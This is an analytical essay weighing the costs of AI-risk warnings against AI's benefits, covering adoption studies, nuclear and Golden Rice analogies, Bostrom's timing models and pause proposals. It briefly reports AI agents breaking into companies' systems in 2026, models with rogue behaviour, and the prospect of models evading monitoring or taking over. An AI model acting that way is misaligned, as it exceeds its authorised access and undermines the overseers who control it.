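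If general nervousness about AI kept teachers from using it, teachers in calmer countries should use it more. Japan was among the least nervous countries in a 2023 Ipsos poll, but in the OECD's 2024 survey of teachers, fewer than a fifth of those in Japan had used AI in their work during the past year, compared with around three quarters in Singapore. One country isn't enough to refute a general pattern, and Japanese teachers work long hours and have little time to learn new tools. Across the OECD, though, three quarters of the teachers who hadn't used AI said they lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with it.

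A teacher who refuses AI doesn't always deprive pupils of a benefit. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students who had only their notes, but then did 17% worse in an exam without it. A second version, which gave teacher-written hints instead of answers, raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm. Students would therefore have been better off without the first chatbot, but would have missed some good practice without the second, although it didn't clearly raise their exam results.

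### Weather forecasts and power grids

The public has almost no say in whether meteorologists use AI, so its fears are unlikely to slow them. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one. The centre says the AI model is up to 20% better on some measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. That summer India's government used AI to predict when the monsoon would arrive and sent the forecast to about 38 million farmers, who need to know when to sow. The American weather service followed in December 2025 with an AI model that needs 0.3% of the computing power of its traditional counterpart.

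Forecasters hesitate to rely on AI alone because it can be less accurate in the cases that matter most. The first version of the American AI model tracks hurricanes well but is worse than the older model at predicting their strength. AI models learn from past weather, so they also tend to underestimate heat or wind beyond anything on record. Forecasters therefore still run both kinds of model. This is ordinary professional caution, and running the AI model as well takes little extra computing power.

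Power companies have further to go, and there are few reliable figures on how many use AI to run their grids. The International Energy Agency estimates in *Energy and AI* (2025) that sensors and AI could free as much as 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing transmission lines, mainly by calculating how much current each line can safely carry in the weather at the time. The agency attributes slow progress to missing data, outdated equipment, a shortage of skills, and rules on regulation and security. Grid operators also fear blackouts. A faulty program that overloads a line can cut off power to a city, so operators would have the same reason for caution if nobody had heard of superintelligence.

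### Trials, backlogs and permits

On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is the last and largest stage of testing before approval. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from choosing a biological target to choosing the molecule in early 2021. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well. On that schedule, testing would take roughly nine years in total, six times as long as the part that AI made faster.

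An earlier 12-week trial gave some grounds for hope. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. But only 71 people took part, and patients with scarred lungs need to know whether the effect lasts. Regulators have required trials like these since the 1960s, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and they also require them for drugs found without AI.

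Scientists in other fields also find that the later steps take up the time. Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to testing and checking. A laboratory with more hypotheses than it can test needs technicians and equipment, and reassuring its staff about AI would, if anything, lengthen the backlog.

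Utah has let AI through one of these bottlenecks. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the state began a pilot on 5 October that lets Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A doctor approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and similar treatments. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 medicines for chronic conditions.

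These limits slow the service down only for the first few hundred patients, and they are meant to prevent bad prescriptions. Utah also started the pilot even though fear of uncontrolled AI was about as high as it has ever been, a few weeks after news that AI agents had broken into companies' systems.

### Experiments on fear and use

Experiments can show, at least on a small scale, what people would have done without the warnings, which adoption figures can't. Few experiments have tested warnings about extinction in particular. Hoes and Gilardi's article on frightening headlines reports what readers believed about AI, but not whether they would still use it.

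Experiments with other messages show that bad news can put people off the product it describes. Anania and colleagues (2018) found that people who read negative information about driverless vehicles were less willing to ride in one than those who read positive information. For talk of extinction to deter people from using AI, fear of one AI system would also have to spread to others. Longoni, Cian and Kyung found something like this in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023). Their participants read about a mistake in a public service, such as wrongly calculated disability benefits, made either by an algorithm or by a person. Those who read about the algorithm were more inclined to expect similar mistakes from another algorithm elsewhere than the others were to expect them from another person. People seem to think algorithms differ less from one another than individual officials do.

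This is the best experimental support for Huang's complaint. If the failure of a benefits program in one state can lower trust in a program in another, an AI agent that hacks a company might lower trust in the software in a clinic. But Longoni and colleagues' participants read about real failures in similar tasks. It remains to be tested whether a warning about a future superintelligence would have the same effect on trust in a weather forecast or a mathematics tutor.

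People also avoid medical AI for reasons unrelated to large-scale danger. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered students a free assessment of their stress levels. Of the students offered an assessment by a person, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those offered one by a computer, although both groups heard that the two were equally accurate. Further experiments suggested that people expected the computer to overlook whatever was unusual about them.

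There is less evidence on whether frightening messages increase support for restrictions. The closest experiments concern job losses. Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019) describes three experiments in which American workers learned how far automation threatened jobs. They came to believe in the threat, but their views on welfare, trade and immigration didn't change. This is a reason to doubt that alarm automatically leads people to demand new policies. The results may not apply to restrictions on AI, though, because limiting a technology is a much more obvious response to fear of it than changing immigration policy.

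Visible safety testing seems to make people more willing to use AI. Ploug and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 Danes to choose between imaginary hospital systems. Their choices depended most on whether a doctor remained responsible for the final decision, then on whether the AI's decisions could be explained, and then on whether anyone had tested it for discrimination. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues found that a label showing that an auditor had approved an AI system raised trust and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high, as in medical diagnosis.

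Tests can also make people less willing to use AI when they turn up faults. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they saw it do better than a human forecaster. Participants forgave the human's mistakes more easily. A company that published every failed test might therefore lose customers to one that tested nothing. This is a fair argument for making every company test to the same standard.

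All these studies measured choices made within minutes, and most of the choices were hypothetical. Patients with a lump in their breast may accept help from software that they would turn down in an online survey.

### Nuclear power

There is stronger evidence from earlier technologies that fear can lead to deaths. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, Germany first shut down about half of its nuclear capacity, then the rest by 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate how each would have run without the closures. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. An earlier version estimated that the added air pollution caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The published version puts the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion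 a year, mostly from such deaths, and concludes that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of nuclear accidents to think the closures worthwhile.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan stopped all its reactors and imported more fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. Households used less heating, and more people died in cold weather. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, compared cold-weather deaths in places where prices had risen by different amounts. An earlier version of their study estimates at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be more than 4,500. The evacuation around Fukushima killed roughly 1,200 people, many of them old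 or ill, and the researchers cite a projection of about 130 eventual deaths from radiation.

The comparison with nuclear power holds in an important respect. Fear of a rare catastrophe led governments to close working reactors, and the resulting deaths were hard to see because no individual death could be traced to a closure. If fear of AI led hospitals to switch off software that detects cancers, the resulting deaths would be equally hard to see.

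The comparison with nuclear power fails in other ways. A reactor's benefits and dangers come from the same machine, so a government that feared the danger had to give up the electricity. Someone who fears superintelligence has no such reason to switch off a program that reads X-rays. That distinction is becoming less reliable, since a doctor or pupil may now be using a frontier model, the kind of system the warnings are about. Ministers could also close Germany's reactors with a single decision, whereas AI's users are spread across millions of clinics, classrooms and phones. Finally, the closures followed a real accident. Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 but later extended the reactors' lives, and it reversed that extension only after the Fukushima accident a few months later.

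AI's nearest equivalent to a nuclear accident so far is the series of break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. Governments responded with audits, bills and a voluntary accord, and did not turn off useful systems. But the break-ins killed nobody, and an AI accident that killed many people might provoke a much harsher reaction. Anyone who wants to keep AI's benefits therefore has a reason to prevent such an accident, as the nuclear industry did.

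### Golden Rice

The case of Golden Rice more closely matches the fear that alarm about one kind of AI will hold back another. Scientists genetically modified the rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. Campaigners opposed genetically modified crops in general because they feared harm to health and the environment and objected to corporate control over seeds. Golden Rice became one of their main targets.

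Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimate that India lost at least 1.4 million life years over about a decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. A life year is one year of healthy life, so a child who dies at five may lose more than sixty, and blindness also counts for part of each year lived with it. They also calculate that a government weighing costs and benefits would have delayed approval this long only if it believed the rice would do at least $199 million worth of harm a year. Since research had found no such harm, they attribute the delay to the opposition's political influence.

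The estimate assumes that the rice was ready for farmers at the start of that decade, which is doubtful. The first version contained too little beta-carotene, and scientists didn't produce a much richer one until 2005. Breeders then had trouble getting good yields from local varieties. The anthropologists Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied the crop in the Philippines, think these problems explain more of the delay than the protests do. But opponents had some effect. Activists destroyed a trial field there in 2013, and in 2024, three years after the country became the first to approve the rice for commercial growing, a court revoked the permit.

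People feared genetically modified crops as a class, as they do AI, and that fear extended to Golden Rice, which seems to have been safe. Families who needed the rice also had far less political influence than the campaigners. Farmers could not plant Golden Rice until a government allowed it, but most uses of AI in schools need no such permission, and students took up chatbots faster than their schools could decide what to do about them. Officials do have to approve diagnostic devices and changes to how a power grid runs, so public fear could do more damage there than in classrooms. Utah's pilot, for instance, depends on the state's permission, which officials could withdraw long before anyone knew whether AI prescribing was good for patients.

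## What slowing advanced AI would cost in lost benefits

Some fear that rules or a pause prompted by warnings of extinction will deprive people of the benefits of advanced AI. Unlike Golden Rice, which already existed while families went without it, these benefits have not been invented yet. Jecker and colleagues briefly made this argument about delay, warning that halting AI could keep new treatments from patients.

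The argument is still mostly about the future, because no pause followed the 2023 open letter and California's law on frontier models mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But by late 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading laboratory, wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and also that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right about the cures, delaying them could lead to deaths, though it is unclear how many.

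### Safety before speed

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considers an extreme version of this question. It estimates how many people could live around the stars of our galactic supercluster if humanity settled it. Even on its most cautious assumptions, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that developing technology as fast as possible should not be the priority.

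Bostrom says that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for one billion years, a 10-million-year delay would use up 1% of that time, and cutting the risk by one percentage point would gain the same amount on average. If the future could be longer than that, the same cut in risk would be worth a longer delay. Any delay people could realistically cause is far shorter, so by his argument safety comes first.

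This conclusion depends on counting people who might never exist. On a person-affecting view, we should be concerned mainly with people who are alive now or will be born anyway. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each living person, a harm Bostrom put in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. He added that if new technology might stop ageing within our lifetimes, people alive today would have a strong interest in faster progress, because they would need to survive until it arrived. They would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

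### Superintelligence as risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs the risk of building superintelligence against the harm of delaying it. Bostrom compares building it to heart surgery, which may kill a patient who would otherwise die of the disease. The disease stands for the deaths that already happen, about 170,000 every day.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has probability x of killing everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. These figures compare launching now with never launching, and they don't mean that Bostrom finds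 a 97% risk acceptable.

He then adds the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. The table shows how long people should wait, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if their only goal is to maximize their life expectancy.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
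| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The falls are relative, so a year of research that cuts a 20% risk by 10% lowers it to 18%, a drop of two percentage points. But in the model 2.5% of people die each year, and four in five of them would have survived a launch at 20% risk, so a year's wait also loses about 2% of people who would otherwise have lived. Once the risk is a little below 20%, waiting loses more lives than it saves, which is why the wait is short.

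Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future, expect a better life after the launch, or value each extra year less than the one before. Most still favour short delays. A more detailed version separates the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a deliberate pause once it exists. AGI is roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can. He expects safety research to go fastest when researchers can study the real system. If AGI is five years away and the risk is 20% today, the best pause in one of his scenarios is about nine months. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down just before releasing it widely.

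The short delays depend heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the best wait under the same equations, for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, would be almost 11 years instead of eight months. The model also greatly overstates how many lives would be lost to a delay of a year or two. It assigns everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million. The gap would narrow over a longer delay as today's population aged.

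Other models give different results because they count different things. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. Bostrom leaves future generations out of the 2026 paper and says its results don't by themselves support any policy. Someone who accepts his 2003 argument can accept all the 2026 calculations and still put safety first.

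The paper says little about near-term benefits. Most of the gain it describes comes from rejuvenation medicine that only superintelligence would invent, so we can't use it to estimate what patients would lose next year if companies trained their next models more slowly.

### A break-even calculation

A simpler calculation can include benefits of any kind. Suppose a delay of T years means that AI saves b fewer lives a year, and that a share f of those lives depends on the systems being slowed. The delay then costs f × b × T lives. Extinction would kill all N people alive, about 8.2 billion, so a delay that lowers its probability by p saves p × N lives on average. For people alive now, the delay is worth it if

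p > f × b × T / N

The table shows how much a one-year delay would have to lower the risk.

| Lives AI would save in a year (b) | Share that depends on slowed systems (f) | Necessary fall in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | All (1) | 0.012 percentage points |
| 1 million | A fifth (0.2) | 0.0024 percentage points |
| 60 million | All (1) | 0.73 percentage points |

One million lives a year is more than malaria takes. Sixty million is roughly everyone who dies in a year, so the last row describes an AI that would prevent every death as soon as it arrived. Even in that case, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, Evan Hubinger's minimum, should accept a year's delay that lowers it to 9.2%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should refuse, because no delay could lower it by the required 0.73 percentage points. That person could still accept a delay that meant a million more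 deaths if it removed about an eighth of the risk.

The calculation treats all deaths alike, though most people who die in a given year are old. If the patients who die because of a delay would have lived another 10 years on average, and extinction would take 40 years from everyone, the thresholds fall to a quarter of those in the table. Counting future generations lowers them much further. Counting quality of life can raise them, because a delay may also leave people in pain or children without a good tutor, and b includes only deaths.

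The calculation also assumes that the length of the delay is known. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that investment drives AI's rapid progress and would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of little money and slow progress. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) says she thinks the danger of never restarting is low, and compares the worry to that of a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. She has a point, since a technology that could cure cancer would have supporters. But even a small chance of a very long pause matters. If a one-year pause had a 5% chance of lasting 50 years, almost three and a half years of benefits would be at stake on average.

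According to the economist Justin Wolfers, the economic loss would be smaller than the size of the AI boom suggests. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), he calculates that America's investment in AI amounts to only a year or two of the country's economic growth. Most people would give up that much to avoid a real chance of extinction, though the figure doesn't include what the investment would have produced.

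The weakest assumption is that delay lowers the risk. Bostrom lists many ways it could fail or backfire. Developers might move to less careful countries, or governments might exempt their armed forces, which would shift the work towards weapons. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. People might also pause too early, see no result, and refuse to pause again when it would help. If a delay raises the risk of extinction as well as postponing AI's life-saving benefits, no value of b can justify it.

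Even supporters of a slowdown don't expect extra time alone to be enough. Suppose the risk is 10%, and a year's delay gives governments a one-in-ten chance of agreeing on measures that halve it. The delay then lowers the risk by half a percentage point on average. That is about 40 times the reduction needed to offset a million deaths caused by the delay, but too little to offset 60 million.

### Which benefits need new frontier models

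Most of the medical and climate applications that critics cite don't need a frontier model. AlphaFold, the programs that help British hospitals read chest scans, and the models that forecast the monsoon are narrow systems, each built for one kind of task. If every AI company stopped training general models, these systems would still work, and their makers could keep improving them.

Tutoring and doctors' paperwork depend more on general models, but a pause on new models wouldn't remove those already in use. So f should count only the benefits that need systems nobody has trained yet, which makes it smaller than it first appears. In the next year or two, many hospitals and schools will still be learning to use the models they have.

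Some people would go further and build narrow AI without ever building superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argued in 2025 that society could get most of what it wants from AI tools that remain under human control. He would prohibit systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. On this view, AI can still help provide drugs for patients without anyone risking a machine that can outwit its makers.

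Narrow AI systems need a well-defined problem and a lot of good data. AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades. Nobody has a comparable collection of solved cases for ageing or Alzheimer's disease, where researchers don't yet agree on what to measure. Progress there may require AI that works more like a scientist and can read the literature, propose an explanation and design an experiment to test it.

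General models have begun to do some of this work. In 2025 Google introduced an "AI co-scientist" built on its general-purpose model, Gemini. The system suggested existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia, and some of them inhibited the cancer cells in laboratory tests. General models also write code for researchers who build narrow tools, so slowing general models could slow the development of those tools too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, who trained as a biologist, says he moved into AI because he believed it would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research.

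So f is probably small for benefits in the next two years, but it could be close to 1 over ten years if general models come to make most discoveries. A drug discovered a year late still reaches patients a year late, even if it takes nine years to test. The delay does less harm only if the drug would have had to wait for a trial anyway, which is plausible in fields where scientists already have more ideas than they can test.

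Nobody has measured f, but it matters less than the other unknowns. Raising f from a fifth to one multiplies the threshold by five, whereas raising the number of lives saved each year from one million to 60 million multiplies it by 60. A critic who wants to show that a pause would sacrifice too much would therefore make a stronger case by showing that new models are about to save tens of millions of lives a year than by showing that f is high.

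### What the computing thresholds cover

Existing rules on frontier models mostly don't apply to narrow systems. California's law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. DeepMind trained the 2020 version of AlphaFold in about 11 days on 128 processor cores, which even at full speed would have performed less than a ten-thousandth of that number. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, which takes time and money, but neither law imposes a waiting period.

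President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded, was one exception. It set a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, since such models might help someone design a pathogen. Developers above the threshold only had to report to the government, but a future rule with the same lower threshold for biological models could delay specialised research if it required approval instead.

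In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less computing than the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's law (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026)). He attributes this to rapid improvement in algorithms. The law could therefore miss some of the models that lawmakers had in mind.

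The outlook is worse for international agreements that would enforce a pause by monitoring large data centres. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, worries that smaller, unmonitored data centres may soon be able to train dangerous models, if they can't already. One reply points out that Kaplan's figure covers most models, and that the strongest may still need more. Another says that secret projects would be easier than the designers of one such agreement assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. A shorter pause would mean fewer lost benefits, but also less time for safety researchers.

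Lawmakers could respond by lowering the threshold. A threshold of 10^25 operations would still be more than a thousand times what AlphaFold needed, so it could cover many more frontier models while exempting most narrow medical tools. But lawmakers would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved, and it would eventually cover the modest general models that a school or clinic might run for itself.

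The alternative is to regulate models based on what they can do. Anthropic proposes looking at a model's overall abilities, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI development it does. A program that reads X-rays would pass easily. General models that are very good at biology are the difficult cases, since they could help design weapons as well as drugs.

### What a slowdown would restrict

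The slowdowns under discussion in late 2026 differ enormously in how much benefit would be lost. The smallest is Anthropic's commitment not to use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Hospitals, for example, could still use Claude under this commitment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers two weeks hopelessly inadequate, and so short a wait seems unlikely to do much good or much harm.

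OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on pretraining loss, until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and assist users. Products could still improve under such a cap. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Because models can become more capable with almost no change in loss, a cap on loss alone might do little for safety. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a cap would help, but less than other ways of slowing down, and that companies could game it.

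One proposal for slowing AI might even increase its near-term benefits. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies shift computing power from making AI more capable to safety research and serving customers. In its illustration, the share for improving capabilities falls from 64% to 19%, and the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Doctors and teachers could then use existing models more cheaply or more often, but would wait longer for better ones. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They say this probably wouldn't prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up stronger rules.

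Such a cap needs a definition of work on capabilities, and that definition could restrict useful products. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would exempt narrow product development. But they would rather restrict some harmless work than let companies disguise dangerous work, and they would consider dropping the exemption if it proved too hard to apply. A company that used a lot of computing power to adapt a general model for cancer diagnosis might then have to count that work towards its cap. A small firm that used little computing power would hardly be affected. Jecker and colleagues foresaw this problem when they doubted that anyone could tell which research is dangerous.

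In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better AI algorithms. Banning that research could also slow narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which depended on better algorithms. Bostrom notes that their treaty would have no end date. If it lasted 50 years and led to a million additional deaths a year, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points to offset those deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is almost certain without a ban, so they would consider that loss small by comparison. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would expect the ban to cause more deaths than it could prevent among people alive today.

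## Whether to warn the public or only experts and officials

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their case for a ban as a book for general readers, a new approach for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about advanced AI sooner, but then began to worry that such AI could be dangerous. For most of the next two decades, MIRI studied how to keep advanced AI under control and spoke mainly to researchers and donors. By early 2024 it had concluded that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default, and had begun to prioritize policy and public communication.

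Many people who share MIRI's fear think it is a mistake to campaign in public and would rather brief officials and engineers. They have six main arguments, none of which depends on losing AI's near-term benefits. Public alarm might make the danger from AI worse even if hospitals and schools lost nothing.

### Attention hazards and sales pitches

Bostrom named the attention hazard in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, which catalogues the ways true information can do harm. This is the danger of drawing attention to a powerful idea, and it can exist even when the idea is already public, because people looking for a weapon have many options and don't know which are worth their time. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

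With AI, the worry is that warnings will encourage ambitious people, more than malicious ones. Anyone who warns that machines could outwit humanity is also saying that such machines are possible and would make their owners very powerful. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, and the founders' statements support this. Elon Musk recommended the book in August 2014. Sam Altman praised it in early 2015, in a blog post that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. That May he told Musk that nobody could stop AI and that someone other than Google should build it first. They launched OpenAI in December. In 2023 Altman said Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence, partly by helping DeepMind get funding.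 DeepMind's founders had met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that MIRI organised.

So the warnings helped create two leading laboratories. It's harder to say how much sooner advanced AI arrived as a result. Google bought DeepMind about six months before *Superintelligence* came out, and neural networks had been improving quickly since 2012, so Google would probably have pursued the technology anyway.

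A bigger problem for the argument is that Musk, Altman and Thiel, who acted on the warnings, were investors and technologists, the sort of people who would still hear them if safety work stayed with specialists. A schoolteacher who learns about superintelligence can't build it, but an official who learns from a private briefing that AI could decide wars may well fund a military programme. The attention hazard is therefore a better reason to be careful when warning powerful people than to keep quiet in public. It is also weaker than it was in 2014, because companies have since invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and people would notice it without a warning.

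Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that even sincere warnings of doom can help sell AI, because customers will assume that a technology able to end civilisation can also handle their email. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September and insisted that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt".

Serazio, a professor of communication, has also studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI, and his findings count against the charge. The commercials promise efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs, or offer help with book clubs and eulogies. If companies believed that fear of extinction won customers, they would presumably have used it in their ads. Raw power may impress investors more than customers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. But Swoboda and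 colleagues found no evidence that talk of existential risk had increased investment.

### Party lines

*Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, a forum post, leans towards warning experts and policymakers rather than the public, and gives polarisation as its first reason. If one party adopts safety as its cause, the other may resist it, and the first will fit safety into its existing ideology and ignore concerns that don't belong there. Its other reasons include that mass persuasion encourages demagoguery, whereas a conversation among a few people can stay better informed, and that governments already deal with asteroids and biological weapons without popular demand.

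American polls from 2025 show little division between the parties over AI. Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a Gallup survey that spring, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. The gap was wider in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, where Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast. The pollsters asked different questions, so the wider gap may not reflect a trend. Even this gap is small next to the one on climate change, which 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called a major threat to the country in a 2022 Pew survey.

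The AI gap may also have little to do with campaigners. President Trump has allied himself closely with AI companies, which gives Democrats a reason to distrust AI and Republicans a reason to trust it. In 2025, Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. If the gap reverses under a Democratic president, campaigners probably didn't cause it.

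Felix de Simone, an organiser for the protest group PauseAI US who used to work in environmental policy, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that campaigners must avoid the fate of climate change "at all costs". The Statement on Superintelligence had signers from both sides of US politics, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden.

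The forum post also concedes that AI became a political issue before anyone had done much to win voters over to safety, and that a few people arguing online may be enough to set politicians against each other. So staying quiet offers little protection, and it may even help the companies. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business tends to get its way on issues that voters ignore. The post's own example of quiet cooperation between the parties, subsidies for corn, fits his argument. Unlike asteroid risk, AI risk involves an industry that lobbies. In August 2025 some AI companies and investors launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry.

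### Crying wolf

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, admired the campaign that made the risk of human extinction from AI front-page news in 2023, but he feared that it had succeeded too soon. He thought dangerous AI was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30. He imagined that by 2028 people would have enjoyed AI's benefits and put up with some ordinary harms, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. Yet the real danger might just be starting, and politicians who had risked their reputations on it before would be reluctant to do so again.

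Research on natural disasters gives this worry some support. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. False alarms seem to matter less for hurricanes. Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed coastal residents who were ordered to evacuate twice in one summer. The first storm missed them, but this had little influence on whether they left the second time.

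One reader told Ó hÉigeartaigh that AI would keep improving so visibly that few people would accuse the campaigners of crying wolf, and he agreed this was a strong counterargument. AI has since advanced faster than he expected, and a politician who took the warnings of 2023 seriously doesn't look foolish now. Three years after those warnings, AI agents had broken into companies' systems, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and the company's head wanted the whole industry to slow down.

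But faster progress has also brought warnings that catastrophe could come within a few years. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If that hasn't happened by 2031, critics will remember the warning. Serazio already uses earlier warnings against the campaigners. His article opens with rogue behaviour by a new model and pleas for a moratorium, then reveals that all this happened in 2023.

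Even a correct warning will usually look like a false alarm. If the chance of extinction within ten years is 10%, there is a 90% chance that humanity survives the decade and many people conclude that the fear was groundless. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised saying plainly that nobody knows the date, and that the work has to start early because it will take a long time. That advice applies to private briefings too, since ministers who hear the same warning every year can lose patience just as voters can.

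### Drift and fixed demands

Leicht makes the most detailed case against a popular campaign in his September 2025 essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He thinks a movement can hold on to vague ideas and specific demands, but can't keep revising its demands as the technology changes. A campaign to stop at the level of GPT-4, or to limit training to 10^25 operations, would already be unworkable. Kaplan's disclosure that most recent Claude models fall below California's threshold supports the same point.

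Leicht compares AI with road safety, where campaigners can switch from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people are dying. Extinction risk has no similar measure, so supporters can't tell whether they are winning, and a change of demands may feel like betrayal.

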